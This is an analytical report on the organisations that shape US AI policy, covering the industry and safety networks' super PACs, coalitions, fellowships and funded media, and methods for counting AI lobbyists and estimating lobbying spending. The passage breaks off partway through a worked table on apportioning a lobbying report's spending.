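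Public First Action paid the $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates, before a Democratic congressional primary in Colorado. The fund spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel and $1 million on advertisements against his opponent. Voters couldn't learn the source of the money before the primary because the fund's next FEC report was not due until July. A spokesman for Public First confirmed the gift but said that the fund "decided which advertisements to run". The arrangement was legal and the spokesman's account may be true, but the gift equalled everything the fund spent on the race, which suggests that both sides understood what the money was for.

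Anthropic also has its own political action committee, AnthroPAC, which is easy to confuse with the Public First network. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes it as a conventional company PAC. Employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year, and it can donate directly to candidates, which a super PAC cannot. The map should connect AnthroPAC to Anthropic, but not to Public First unless evidence of a connection appears.

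### Charities with lobbying arms

Many advocacy groups pair a charity, which does research and public education, with a 501(c)(4) that lobbies. The two can share a name and a purpose, but they need separate accounts because a charity can't avoid its lobbying limit by passing tax-deductible donations to the 501(c)(4).

The Center for AI Safety is a charity of this kind. Its partner, the CAIS Action Fund, says it aims to protect American leadership in AI and guard against national security threats. Its priorities include securing computing hardware and preventing malicious use. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, was previously a chief of staff in Congress. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax returns, shows that the Action Fund formed in July 2023 and had two employees, $718,870 in revenue and $139,139 in expenses that year. Those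 figures cover less than six months, so they are a poor guide to its present size.

A study of positions should count the charity and the Action Fund as one organisation, because they are unlikely to disagree in public. But a study of money has to keep them separate, because only the Action Fund's spending would normally show up in lobbying reports. It should also count any grant between them only once.

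The industry network uses the same design. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, set up a 501(c)(4) called Virginia Connects to promote data centres to the public. Hendrix (2025), in *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics*, reports that the group sent text messages and leaflets to Virginians while the state legislature was considering bills that could have hurt the industry. One of its videos had 5.7 million views, although its YouTube channel had fewer than 200 subscribers. Judging by its name alone, a reader could mistake Virginia Connects for a residents' group, but its backers include some of the coalition's members, property developers and local chambers of commerce.

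### Trade coalitions

Companies in the same industry often want the same rule changed and share the cost of lobbying for it. The Data Center Coalition, founded in 2019, represents Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and specialist operators such as CoreWeave and Digital Realty. Its revenue rose from $582,558 in 2022 to more than $2.5 million in 2023, and by September 2025 it had 15 full-time staff. Its political action committee has given $50,000 to leadership committees in the Virginia House of Delegates and smaller amounts to 34 state lawmakers. Data Center Coalition's *Members* lists the owners and operators in four tiers, from "Executive" to "General". In January 2025 the coalition added an advisory council for other businesses with a direct stake in the industry.

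The AI Infrastructure Coalition has a wider membership. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) names 15 members, five of them electricity companies. *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* (Plautz and Snider, 2025) also lists the lobbying firm Hogan Lovells as a backer. At least four companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Digital Realty) belong to both coalitions. The AI Infrastructure Coalition's co-chairs are the former senator Kyrsten Sinema and the former Republican congressman Garret Graves. Its executive director, Brian Walsh, previously led two large Republican election groups.

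Members don't necessarily agree on everything, and electricity prices are the clearest example. In Ohio, the Data Center Coalition opposed a plan to make data centres pay more of their grid connection costs in advance, while the local utility, AEP Ohio, supported it. AEP Ohio is not a named member of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, but five other electricity companies are, and they may well oppose Google and Microsoft in similar cases.

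Ben Inskeep of Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, negotiated with the industry over the terms for connecting data centres to the state's grid. Google and Amazon each submitted their own testimony, and the Data Center Coalition brought its own experts. Inskeep told Hendrix that the members' interests are "sometimes aligned, and sometimes competing". His account is good evidence because he considers large data centres a serious threat to his state and has no reason to make the industry look less united than it is.

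A coalition's members unite more easily against a common threat. E&E News' *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* describes a bill that would direct states to consider new policies to keep data centres from raising electricity rates. The Data Center Coalition opposed the bill after lawmakers removed other big electricity users from it, leaving only data centres.

Opponents also build coalitions. The Piedmont Environmental Council helps convene the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition, a group of environmental, conservation and community organisations. The coalition's organisers say they formed it because they were losing every local fight.

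Lists of a bill's supporters are another way to find alliances. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names 25 organisations that backed Senator Ted Cruz's plan for AI, including his SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers apply for waivers from federal rules. The supporters include six companies, among them Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz; trade associations such as TechNet and NetChoice; free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance; and one university, Carnegie Mellon. The list shows that all 25 publicly supported the same proposal, but not that Carnegie Mellon belongs to the industry network or that the free-market groups take AI companies' money.

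### Consultancies

Consulting firms connect organisations that have no formal ties, because a small number of strategists work for many clients and move between them. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced several links to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm and holds a senior post at its parent company, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Nathan Leamer, who heads Build American AI, and Jill Barclay, its legal president, used to work at Targeted Victory. Josh Arnold, another former Targeted Victory executive, lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz.

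Moffatt's link is the strongest of these, because he held positions on both sides at the same time. Leamer, Barclay and Arnold had left the firm, and their shared former employer may only reflect the limited number of Republican digital strategists in Washington. There is better evidence that Build American AI and Leading the Future act together. Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million, and when the nonprofit launched, Moffatt and Vlasto explained its plans to the press, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

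FEC reports don't show whether Targeted Victory itself works for Think Big or American Mission. Both groups send nearly all their money to the two Delaware companies, and any firms those companies hire don't appear in the reports.

Vlasto, one of the consultants, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, and both groups give to Democrats and Republicans and spend heavily against a few critics. Their shared strategist is a likely reason for the resemblance, though anyone could have copied Fairshake's tactics from press reports.

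The safety network has similar connections. Brad Carson, who helps run Public First Action and one of its super PACs, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group. If the Targeted Victory alumni count as a single network, so do Carson's organisations.

### Fellowships, journalism and think tanks

Fellowships, one of the more disputed forms of influence, pay people to work inside other organisations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* cites Horizon's own review of 2025, according to which all its programmes together moved more than 150 people into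 technology policy over three years. Horizon also covers biotechnology and other fields, so neither figure counts only people working on AI. TechCongress, an older programme, places technologists in congressional offices to work on AI and many other subjects.

Critics object that a fellow may help write laws while a private donor pays the salary. Coefficient Giving has been a major funder of Horizon. Horizon's main safeguard is that it accepts no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of funders. That protects fellows from pressure by AI companies, but it doesn't limit the influence of philanthropists who already have strong views about AI. The host office, which supervises the fellow's daily work, probably offers better protection, at least where it has enough expertise to question the advice it gets.

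Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, reports in its profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had completed Horizon's programme stayed in policy or public service, and gives this as a reason to donate. Horizon's critics see the same result as evidence that a few donors can shape a profession over the long term without telling anyone what to think.

Some programmes come closer to paying for a particular message. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen online creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their work during that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the programme and several like it. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group that warns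 about superintelligent AI, pays YouTube channels to make videos on the subject. The industry network does this too. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites a Wired report that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

Presenters did not always agree with the groups that paid them. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow and determined its topic. The episode drew 1.8 million views. Its presenter, Hank Green, told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

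The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI at established news organisations and also publishes Transformer. Coefficient Giving is among its funders, and Tarbell's policy is that donors have no say over what its journalists write. The policy alone is weak evidence of editorial independence. Coverage of its funders' allies is a better test, and Transformer's three articles on the Public First network count in Tarbell's favour.

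Think tanks hold views across the AI policy debate, from the free-market groups on Cruz's list to the AI Now Institute. Former officials from the Obama and Biden administrations are starting the American Innovation Policy Forum to develop a centre-left position before the 2028 election, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which belongs to the safety network, had 29 policy fellows in 2025. Longterm Wiki lists some of the institute's alumni at RAND and the Institute for Progress, but the wiki's own check confirmed only the number of fellows.

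Many of these groups say only in general terms that they are independent. A reader can learn more by looking for a publication that a major funder would have disliked. Few readers will find one quickly, but failing to find one is weak evidence that a group lacks independence, because funders tend to pick researchers who already agree with them.

### Does shared funding amount to central direction?

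David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" implies that a few donors direct the safety network. Opponents of Leading the Future make a similar charge about the industry, and the group's own publicity lends them some support. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reports that the group said at its launch that it would be "the political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry".

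Each election network is clearly directed from the centre. Leading the Future sets its affiliates' budgets, and its leaders speak for Build American AI. Public First Action plays the same role for its three super PACs. It is less clear whether organisations that share only a funder are also centrally directed.

Groups with a common funder have disagreed on important matters, so shared funding does not show that they follow a common agenda. Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, which kept building more powerful models after the institute called for a pause in 2023. Some groups in the safety network now want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, although several of the network's best-known donors have backed a company trying to build very powerful systems.

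The same donors could still have a subtler influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies". He worries that they will hesitate to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the result would be reports and bills that were never written. Sacks, by contrast, thinks the donors make the movement too hostile to AI companies.

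The industry network also has internal divisions. Brockman has been one of Leading the Future's largest donors, but *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) names an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, among the donors to safety-minded candidates. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. The episode is evidence that employees can restrain a donor and that a donor can weaken a group at any time by declining to give again.

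Companies and officials who want light regulation have also built organisations that compete with each other. Sacks backed Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. Leading the Future, a separate group, supports candidates from both parties, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that its launch had irked the White House. This competition suggests that no single body directs both groups.

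Other organisations have worked together without any known common funder. In 2024 the CAIS Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy, jointly sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for developers of the largest AI models. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, records the alliance. More recently, the Future of Life Institute joined labour unions and a conservative think tank in a declaration that called for humans to stay in charge of AI. Its endorsers included Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who disagree on most other issues.

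The Colorado primary is a harder case. Besides the $2 million from Public First Action, Rutinel had the support of You Can Push Back, which spent more than $976,000 and is funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Anthropic employees gave his campaign over $160,000. This support looks planned, and some of the donors may well have talked to each other, but they could also have chosen him independently. People worried about AI had obvious reasons to support Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's AI law and a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. A post on a public forum for effective altruists had also recommended him in January because of his work on animal welfare, and donors who read the forum could have settled on him without instructions from anyone.

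The safety network's allies also disagree about tactics. Public First supports candidates of both parties. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers that had raised $11.7 million by October 2026, opposes some Democrats and wants the party to take up AI regulation boldly. Curi reports that other Democrats think this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a public-interest group, objects to both camps. She told the Inquirer that the money going into their fight has polarised the subject at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

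The public evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Sacks's. A few donors have decided which safety groups could grow, and those groups mostly hold views the donors like. The donors have real power because they choose whom to fund, and they don't need to give orders to have it. To show central direction, a critic would need evidence such as a grant agreement that required a policy position, or a pattern of groups losing money after they disagreed with a funder. The same standard applies to Andreessen Horowitz and the free-market think tanks.

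This distinction affects how many independent players a map should show. To count separate interests, a map should treat organisations under common control as one player and keep those that share only a funder separate, with a line between them. This rule reduces twelve legal entities to three players: Leading the Future and its five affiliates, Public First Action and its three super PACs, and the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. The two Delaware companies would not change the count, because they could only join a player already on the map.

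## Counting the people

A count of organisations gives the US Chamber of Commerce, which had 91 lobbyists reporting work on AI issues in 2025, the same weight as AI Lab Watch, a watchdog with one member of staff. Counting people corrects for this, but the result depends on the unit. Published figures use three:

- **Individual lobbyists.** Each person counts once, however many clients they have.
- **Lobbyist-client relationships.** Each pairing of a lobbyist with a client counts once, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times.
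- **Full-time equivalents (FTEs).** One FTE is one person's full-time work, or several part-time workers adding up to it.

Suppose a lobbyist spends half her time on AI in 2024, all of it for one client. In 2025 she takes on four more clients and divides the same number of AI hours among all five.

| Year | Individual lobbyists | Relationships | FTEs on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
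| 2025 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The number of relationships has grown fivefold, although the same person is doing the same amount of work on AI.

Individuals are the right unit for questions about the lobbying profession, such as what share of it works on AI. Relationships measure the demand for lobbyists, including which industries are hiring them. FTEs are the best unit for comparing how much work two networks do, but LDA reports don't record hours, so any FTE figure is an estimate.

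### Lobbyists and relationships since 2020

For each year, Tanglis and O'Grady counted the people who reported lobbying on AI issues in at least one quarter, then compared that count with OpenSecrets' total for all federal lobbyists.

| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | All federal lobbyists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11,530 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 12,189 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 12,663 | 11% |
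| 2023 | 2,210 | 12,913 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 13,028 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 13,699 | 26% |

The number rose by 168 percent between 2022 and 2025, but the annual growth rate fell from 66 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025. The slowdown may not have lasted. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Companies can spend more without employing more people, so the 2026 head count is needed to tell whether the slowdown ended.

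Most of the increase since 2022 probably came from people who were already lobbyists. The number of lobbyists who reported AI issues grew by 2,238 in those three years, while the whole profession grew by only 1,036, so the number who did not report AI issues fell by about 1,200. Some of those people will have retired and been replaced by newcomers, but the simplest explanation is that many lobbyists added AI to their existing work.

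The number of lobbyist-client relationships on AI issues grew faster than the number of lobbyists, rising 265 percent from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Over the same period, the average AI-issue lobbyist went from 1.26 AI clients to 1.71. The average client's team barely grew, from 5.5 lobbyists on AI issues to 6.0, so nearly all the growth in relationships came from new clients.

Tanglis and O'Grady consider the number of lobbyist-client relationships a better measure of lobbying activity than the number of lobbyists or clients. It rises when a lobbyist takes on more clients, which a count of lobbyists misses, and when a company hires more lobbyists, which a count of clients misses. It does not measure the hours spent lobbying.

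Lobbyists and lobbying relationships are easy to confuse, partly because Tanglis and O'Grady sometimes call the relationships "lobbyists". *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), a news report on their findings, gives 3,570 lobbyists for 2025 near the top and 6,110 further down. The 6,110 are relationships; if they were people, 45 percent of all federal lobbyists would have worked on AI that year, instead of 26 percent.

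A newer figure has a similar problem, because it may count some lobbyists more than once. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), from a political reform group, reports that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for a combined 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. It adds that 30 of these worked at lobbying firms and represented at least two of the six companies. If these are 324 different people, they had at least 354 relationships with the six companies. If Issue One instead added up the companies' separate lists, it counted those 30 more than once, and there were at most 294 people. The count also covers everything the companies lobbied on, so it isn't an update of the AI-issue figures for 2025.

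The count also depends on the length of the period, because lobbyists come and go. The number lobbying the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 921 in the fourth, according to Common Dreams' *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, which summarises Public Citizen's earlier report. The total for the year was 1,100, more than in any single quarter.

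Variant spellings cause smaller errors. ProPublica's lobbying database page *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* warns that a lobbyist may appear twice if filings spell the name differently, and that some people named on a filing may no longer work for the client.

Tanglis and O'Grady calculate that AI would have ranked fourth among lobbying issues in 2025, behind the federal budget, taxes and health but ahead of defence and energy. They caution that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Lobbyists choose the other issues from a fixed list on the form, but AI isn't on the list, so they mention it in a free-text description. A lobbyist who ticks "Defense" and writes about military AI is counted under both headings. The ranking shows that AI has become a common subject, but not that it takes up more of lobbyists' time than defence does.

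### Who the lobbyists work for

Companies and business associations accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 relationships in 2025, or 82 percent. Unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-business clients accounted for the remaining 1,094, or 18 percent. The split among individual lobbyists could be different because one lobbyist can work for both a software company and a university.

In an earlier report, Public Citizen put the business share at 85 percent in 2023, according to Common Dreams. The fall of three points is weak evidence of a real decline, because the earlier report did not search for data centres. The 18 percent does not measure the combined strength of the safety network and the public-interest groups, because a university that lobbies for AI research money is in the same category as a group that wants to pause AI development.

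The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on AI issues, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, the tax software company Intuit 51, and Amazon and Adobe 48 each. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had 45 each. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, had 44, the chipmaker AMD 43, Andreessen Horowitz 42, and Palantir 16. All these lobbyists may also work on other subjects, and the Chamber's almost certainly do.

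Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the table of the 31 largest employers of AI-issue lobbyists, where the smallest entries have 28. Companies with large general-purpose lobbying teams rank high partly because of the size of those teams. A company that works only on AI can therefore have fewer AI-issue lobbyists than Walmart, which had 28, and still do more lobbying on AI.

The 31 clients in the table are 3 percent of all AI-issue clients and account for 20 percent of the relationships. The other clients average about five lobbyists each, so most AI-issue lobbying comes from many organisations with fairly small teams. The software and services industry had 1,448 relationships, the most of any industry. Tanglis and O’Grady give this as 30 percent of AI lobbyists, but it is 24 percent of the 6,110 relationships. They seem to have calculated the higher figure from corporate clients alone.

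### Staff in the safety network

Lobbying reports leave out most people who work on AI policy, including researchers, press officers and organisers. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best-known estimate for the safety network, puts non-technical AI safety work, mainly governance, research and advocacy, at about 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide in September 2025. The figures for the 45 organisations in its table add up to 489. It estimates another 600 FTEs in technical research, which this comparison excludes.

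McAleese calls each organisation's figure "an intuitive guess" based on its website, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications. He put Google DeepMind's technical safety team at 30 people, but one reader thought it had more than 40. Readers have mostly corrected the figures upwards, so the errors may not fully cancel out in the total.

Seven public bodies, companies and institutes in the table fall outside the safety network. They account for 135 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office. Without them, the total is 354. McAleese categorises the remaining organisations by the kind of work they do.

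| Category | FTEs in the full table | FTEs without the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 161 | 161 |
| Governance | 223 | 88 |
| Advocacy | 79 | 79 |
| Forecasting | 20 | 20 |
| Watchdog and whistleblower support | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 489 | 354 |

Only 22 percent of the 354 FTEs are at organisations that mainly do advocacy. The categories are rough, since a governance institute may brief officials and an advocacy group may publish research. Ten of the governance FTEs are also doubtful, because they belong to the Chinese association that has no staff of its own. Still, the table suggests that most people in the safety network produce research, and that far fewer work mainly on persuading governments.

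Growth is harder to estimate than size. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the non-technical field had 100 FTEs, which implies almost fivefold growth in three years, or about 70 percent a year. His later estimate is about 30 percent a year. The two differ because he has since added organisations he missed in 2022 and changed how he estimates past staffing. His current model assumes that each organisation has had as many staff in every year since it opened as it has now. A reader who had known the field in 2015 said that the technical figure for that year looked too high, and McAleese agreed and attributed the error to this assumption.

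McAleese's older model assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The two models give very different starting points when applied to the 45 organisations in his table.

| Assumption | FTEs in 2022 | Growth by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate at the time | 100 | 4.9-fold |
| Each organisation started with one person and grew steadily | about 158 | 3.1-fold |
| Each organisation already had its 2025 staff | 294 | 1.7-fold |

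The first row probably overstates growth, because it counts organisations that McAleese had overlooked as if they were new. The last row probably understates it, because few organisations stay the same size for years. Threefold growth is a reasonable middle estimate, and is close to the 2.7-fold growth in AI-issue lobbyists over the same period.

### Who is missing from the 500

University researchers are the largest group that McAleese probably undercounts. He includes several university centres, but a professor who studies AI regulation in an ordinary law or politics department is unlikely to appear. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Anyone can choose that label, and some of the 300 work at organisations already in the table, so adding them all to the total would overstate it. In *What happened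 to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, an online discussion of his 2022 estimate, McAleese said he suspected academic work had grown faster than the specialist organisations and that the true total could be much higher.

The table also includes few company policy staff. It lists ten governance FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind, and has no entry for the policy teams at Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft. Civil rights groups and unions are missing too, although some of their staff work on AI. Counting those people would require asking each organisation how it divides its staff's time.

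Some safety organisations are absent as well. Adding the 34 staff of Americans for Responsible Innovation would raise the figure of 354 by almost 10 percent. The group has since announced a dozen new staff to advocate for AI policy in all 50 states (Rocco, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*). Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) reported the launch in September. If none of the dozen were already among the 34, the group now has about 46 people, more than any non-government organisation in McAleese's table.

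AI companies are expanding their policy teams too, but the public announcements give increases without totals. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) reported in September that Anthropic planned to double its Washington staff. Six months later, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reported that the company was tripling its policy team. These increases can't be multiplied together, because the first covers everyone in the Washington office, including product and trust and safety staff, while the second covers the policy team wherever its members work. The two plans may also include some of the same hires.

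Anthropic's federal affairs team includes registered lobbyists, who already appear in the lobbying figures. Jack Clark, a co-founder who previously ran public policy, leads the new Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and society and tests the limits of AI systems. The institute's researchers are not lobbyists, but their findings may well influence lawmakers, so a count of policy staff should state whether it includes them.

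*OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) names three people who have joined OpenAI's global affairs team to work on state politics: Jessica Schumer for the Northeast, Caulder Harvill-Childs for the Southeast and Thomas MacLellan for state policy on cyber defence. Schumer came from Amazon's public policy team and Harvill-Childs from Meta's. When people move between companies in this way, counting hiring announcements overstates the industry network's growth. State lobbying by any of the three would also fall outside the federal count of 3,570.

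### Converting lobbyists into full-time equivalents

The 3,570 lobbyists and 500 safety staff cannot be meaningfully compared as a ratio of about seven to one. The first figure counts everyone who lobbied the US government on AI at any point in a year, most of whom spend only part of their time on AI. The second counts safety staff around the world in a single month, and most of them do not lobby.

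Some of the lobbyists on the larger side of a seven-to-one ratio would be working for the smaller side. Legis1, a lobbying tracker, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation had hired three outside lobbying firms and added a fourth in January 2026. Lobbyists at those firms count towards the federal total but do not appear on the group's staff page.

A fairer comparison would convert the lobbyists to full-time equivalents. The law sets no useful minimum for time spent on AI, because its 20 percent test counts lobbying on all subjects, as a share of the time a lobbyist works for a particular client. An in-house lobbyist who spends 20 percent of her job lobbying, and a quarter of that on AI, spends 5 percent of her time on AI. A lobbyist at an AI company might spend most of the week on it.

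The following table multiplies 3,570 by three possible average shares of working time to show how much the assumption matters. It does not estimate lobbyists' actual hours. The last column assigns 82 percent of each result to business, which assumes that a relationship with a company takes as much time as one with a union or university.

| Average share of time on AI | All lobbyists, in FTEs | Business clients' share, in FTEs |
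|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 179 | 146 |
| 10 percent | 357 | 293 |
| 25 percent | 893 | 732 |

Even the lowest figure for business, 146 FTEs, is higher than the 79 in McAleese's advocacy category, or the 113 in the safety network after adding all 34 staff of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Business therefore probably has more people lobbying Washington on AI than the safety network, especially as many of the 113 work in other countries or do not lobby. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the share of their time that business lobbyists spend on AI, which is unknown, and counting other missing safety groups would narrow it.

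Spending offers a rough check on the table. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts payments for AI-related lobbying at almost $130 million in 2025, about 2.4 percent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* gives for all federal lobbying. If AI took up the same share of the profession's time, it occupied the equivalent of about 330 full-time lobbyists, or 9 percent of the time of the 3,570.

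The calculation depends on what the $130 million includes. If it covers only fees paid to lobbying firms, it should be compared with the $2.81 billion that LegiList records for such fees, which would make AI's share 4.6 percent. Applying that share to all 13,699 federal lobbyists gives about 630 FTEs, or 18 percent of the 3,570 lobbyists' time. Both results assume that every federal lobbyist works full time and that an hour of lobbying on AI costs the same as an hour on anything else. If many lobbyists work part time, or if AI specialists charge more than average, the true number is lower.

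## Measuring lobbying expenditure

A Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) report gives one total for all the issues a client lobbied on, so a published figure for AI lobbying is either the total lobbying spending of selected organisations or an estimate of the share spent on AI.

### Inside an LDA report

Anthropic filed its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 20 April (Anthropic, 2026). The company's entries on the main lines of the form were as follows.

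| Line | What the filer enters | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Registrant and client | Anthropic for both, because it employs its own lobbyists |
| 8 | Year and quarter | January to March 2026 |
| 12 or 13 | A lobbying firm's income from the client, or an organisation's own expenses | Expenses of $1,560,000 |
| 14 | Accounting method for expenses | A, the LDA's own definitions |
| 15 | General issue areas, from a fixed list | Computer industry, science and technology, defence |
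| 16 | Specific issues, in the filer's own words | 16 items under each of the first two areas, 11 under defence |
| 17 | Parts of government contacted | House, Senate and White House Office |
| 18 | Lobbyists, with relevant past government jobs | The same seven people in every area |
| 19 | Interests of foreign entities | None |

Filers complete lines 15 to 19 separately for each issue area but enter only one total dollar amount. One filing, for $1.56 million, lists seven people who lobbied on issues including export controls, children's online safety and the Census Bureau's budget, but doesn't show how much was spent on each issue.

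The missing breakdown hardly matters for Anthropic, because almost every item concerns AI. The purpose of the spending is harder to establish, because the total combines money spent on defending a company's own contracts with money spent on changing the law for everyone. Several items refer to military procurement and "acceptable use policy", which Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) identifies as central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces may use its models.

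Microsoft, a more typical case, lobbied that quarter on tax, digital trade, children's online safety, software patents, cloud computing, copyright and AI in education, according to Axios. An analyst who wants to know what Microsoft spent on AI has to choose a method for estimating AI's share of the total.

### Whole budgets of selected companies

The simplest method is to pick the most important companies and add up all the lobbying spending they report. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) did this for 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations. They spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. A subheading in the analysis gives $41.8 million as the total for April to June alone, but the amounts listed for those months add up to about $21.5 million.

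Anyone can repeat a sum like the $20 million total in Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), but the result depends on which companies are included. Issue One does not list Amazon, whose first-quarter spending of $4.4 million would have raised the total by more than a fifth. It does list ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, whose lobbying spending fell from $2.8 million to about $1.6 million after it settled the dispute over TikTok's ownership. That drop lowered the total for reasons that had little to do with AI.

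Lobbying totals also depend on which parts of a company they include. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One reports $5.3 million in lobbying spending by Alphabet, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $3.57 million by Alphabet's subsidiary Google. The higher figure probably includes spending by other Alphabet businesses or separate payments to lobbying firms.

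Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) reports that the biggest technology companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025. Moore puts the total for 11 of them at more than $105 million. Both totals include a great deal of lobbying on privacy, antitrust, trade and tax.

### Whole budgets of every client that mentions AI

A wider method adds up the full lobbying spending of every client whose report mentions AI. It includes organisations that nobody would think to list, but if one line of a hospital chain's report mentions an algorithm, it also counts all of the chain's Medicare lobbying as AI lobbying.

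Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million for 2025 comes from a version of this method. Its analysts searched lobbying firms' reports for keywords and, when a report contained one, counted the firm's whole income from that client. The keywords include "robotics", "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses" as well as "artificial intelligence". Bloomberg Government warns that some of the money in a report covering several issues may not be for AI work. The figure therefore overstates what clients paid lobbying firms for AI work. It also omits spending on in-house lobbyists, because the analysts left out the reports that organisations file for their own staff.

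The omitted spending is large. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Oprysko, Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 to lobby on AI-related issues, Anthropic paid $490,000 and OpenAI $330,000. Each amount was a little under a third of the company's total lobbying spending. If the same proportion held for every client, the organisations behind the $130 million would have had combined lobbying budgets of about $400 million in 2025. This figure is only a rough indication of how large this method's result could be, because three AI-focused companies are a small sample and many clients have no lobbyists of their own.

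The $130 million covers only fees to lobbying firms, so the estimate of 630 full-time lobbyists on AI uses the right comparison, unlike the estimate of 330. The 630 figure is still probably too high, because Bloomberg Government counted each report's income in full.

### Apportionment

Apportionment is meant to correct the overstatement by assigning only part of each report's spending to AI. Suppose a hospital chain reports $600,000 for one quarter. Two of the 20 specific issues it lists involve AI. One is Medicare payment for AI diagnosis and the other is federal AI standards.

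| Issue area | Specific issues | Issues that mention AI | Lobbyists listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Taxes | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Labour | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Computer industry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst could divide this invented report in several ways.

| Rule | Calculation | AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole report | $600,000 | $600,000 |
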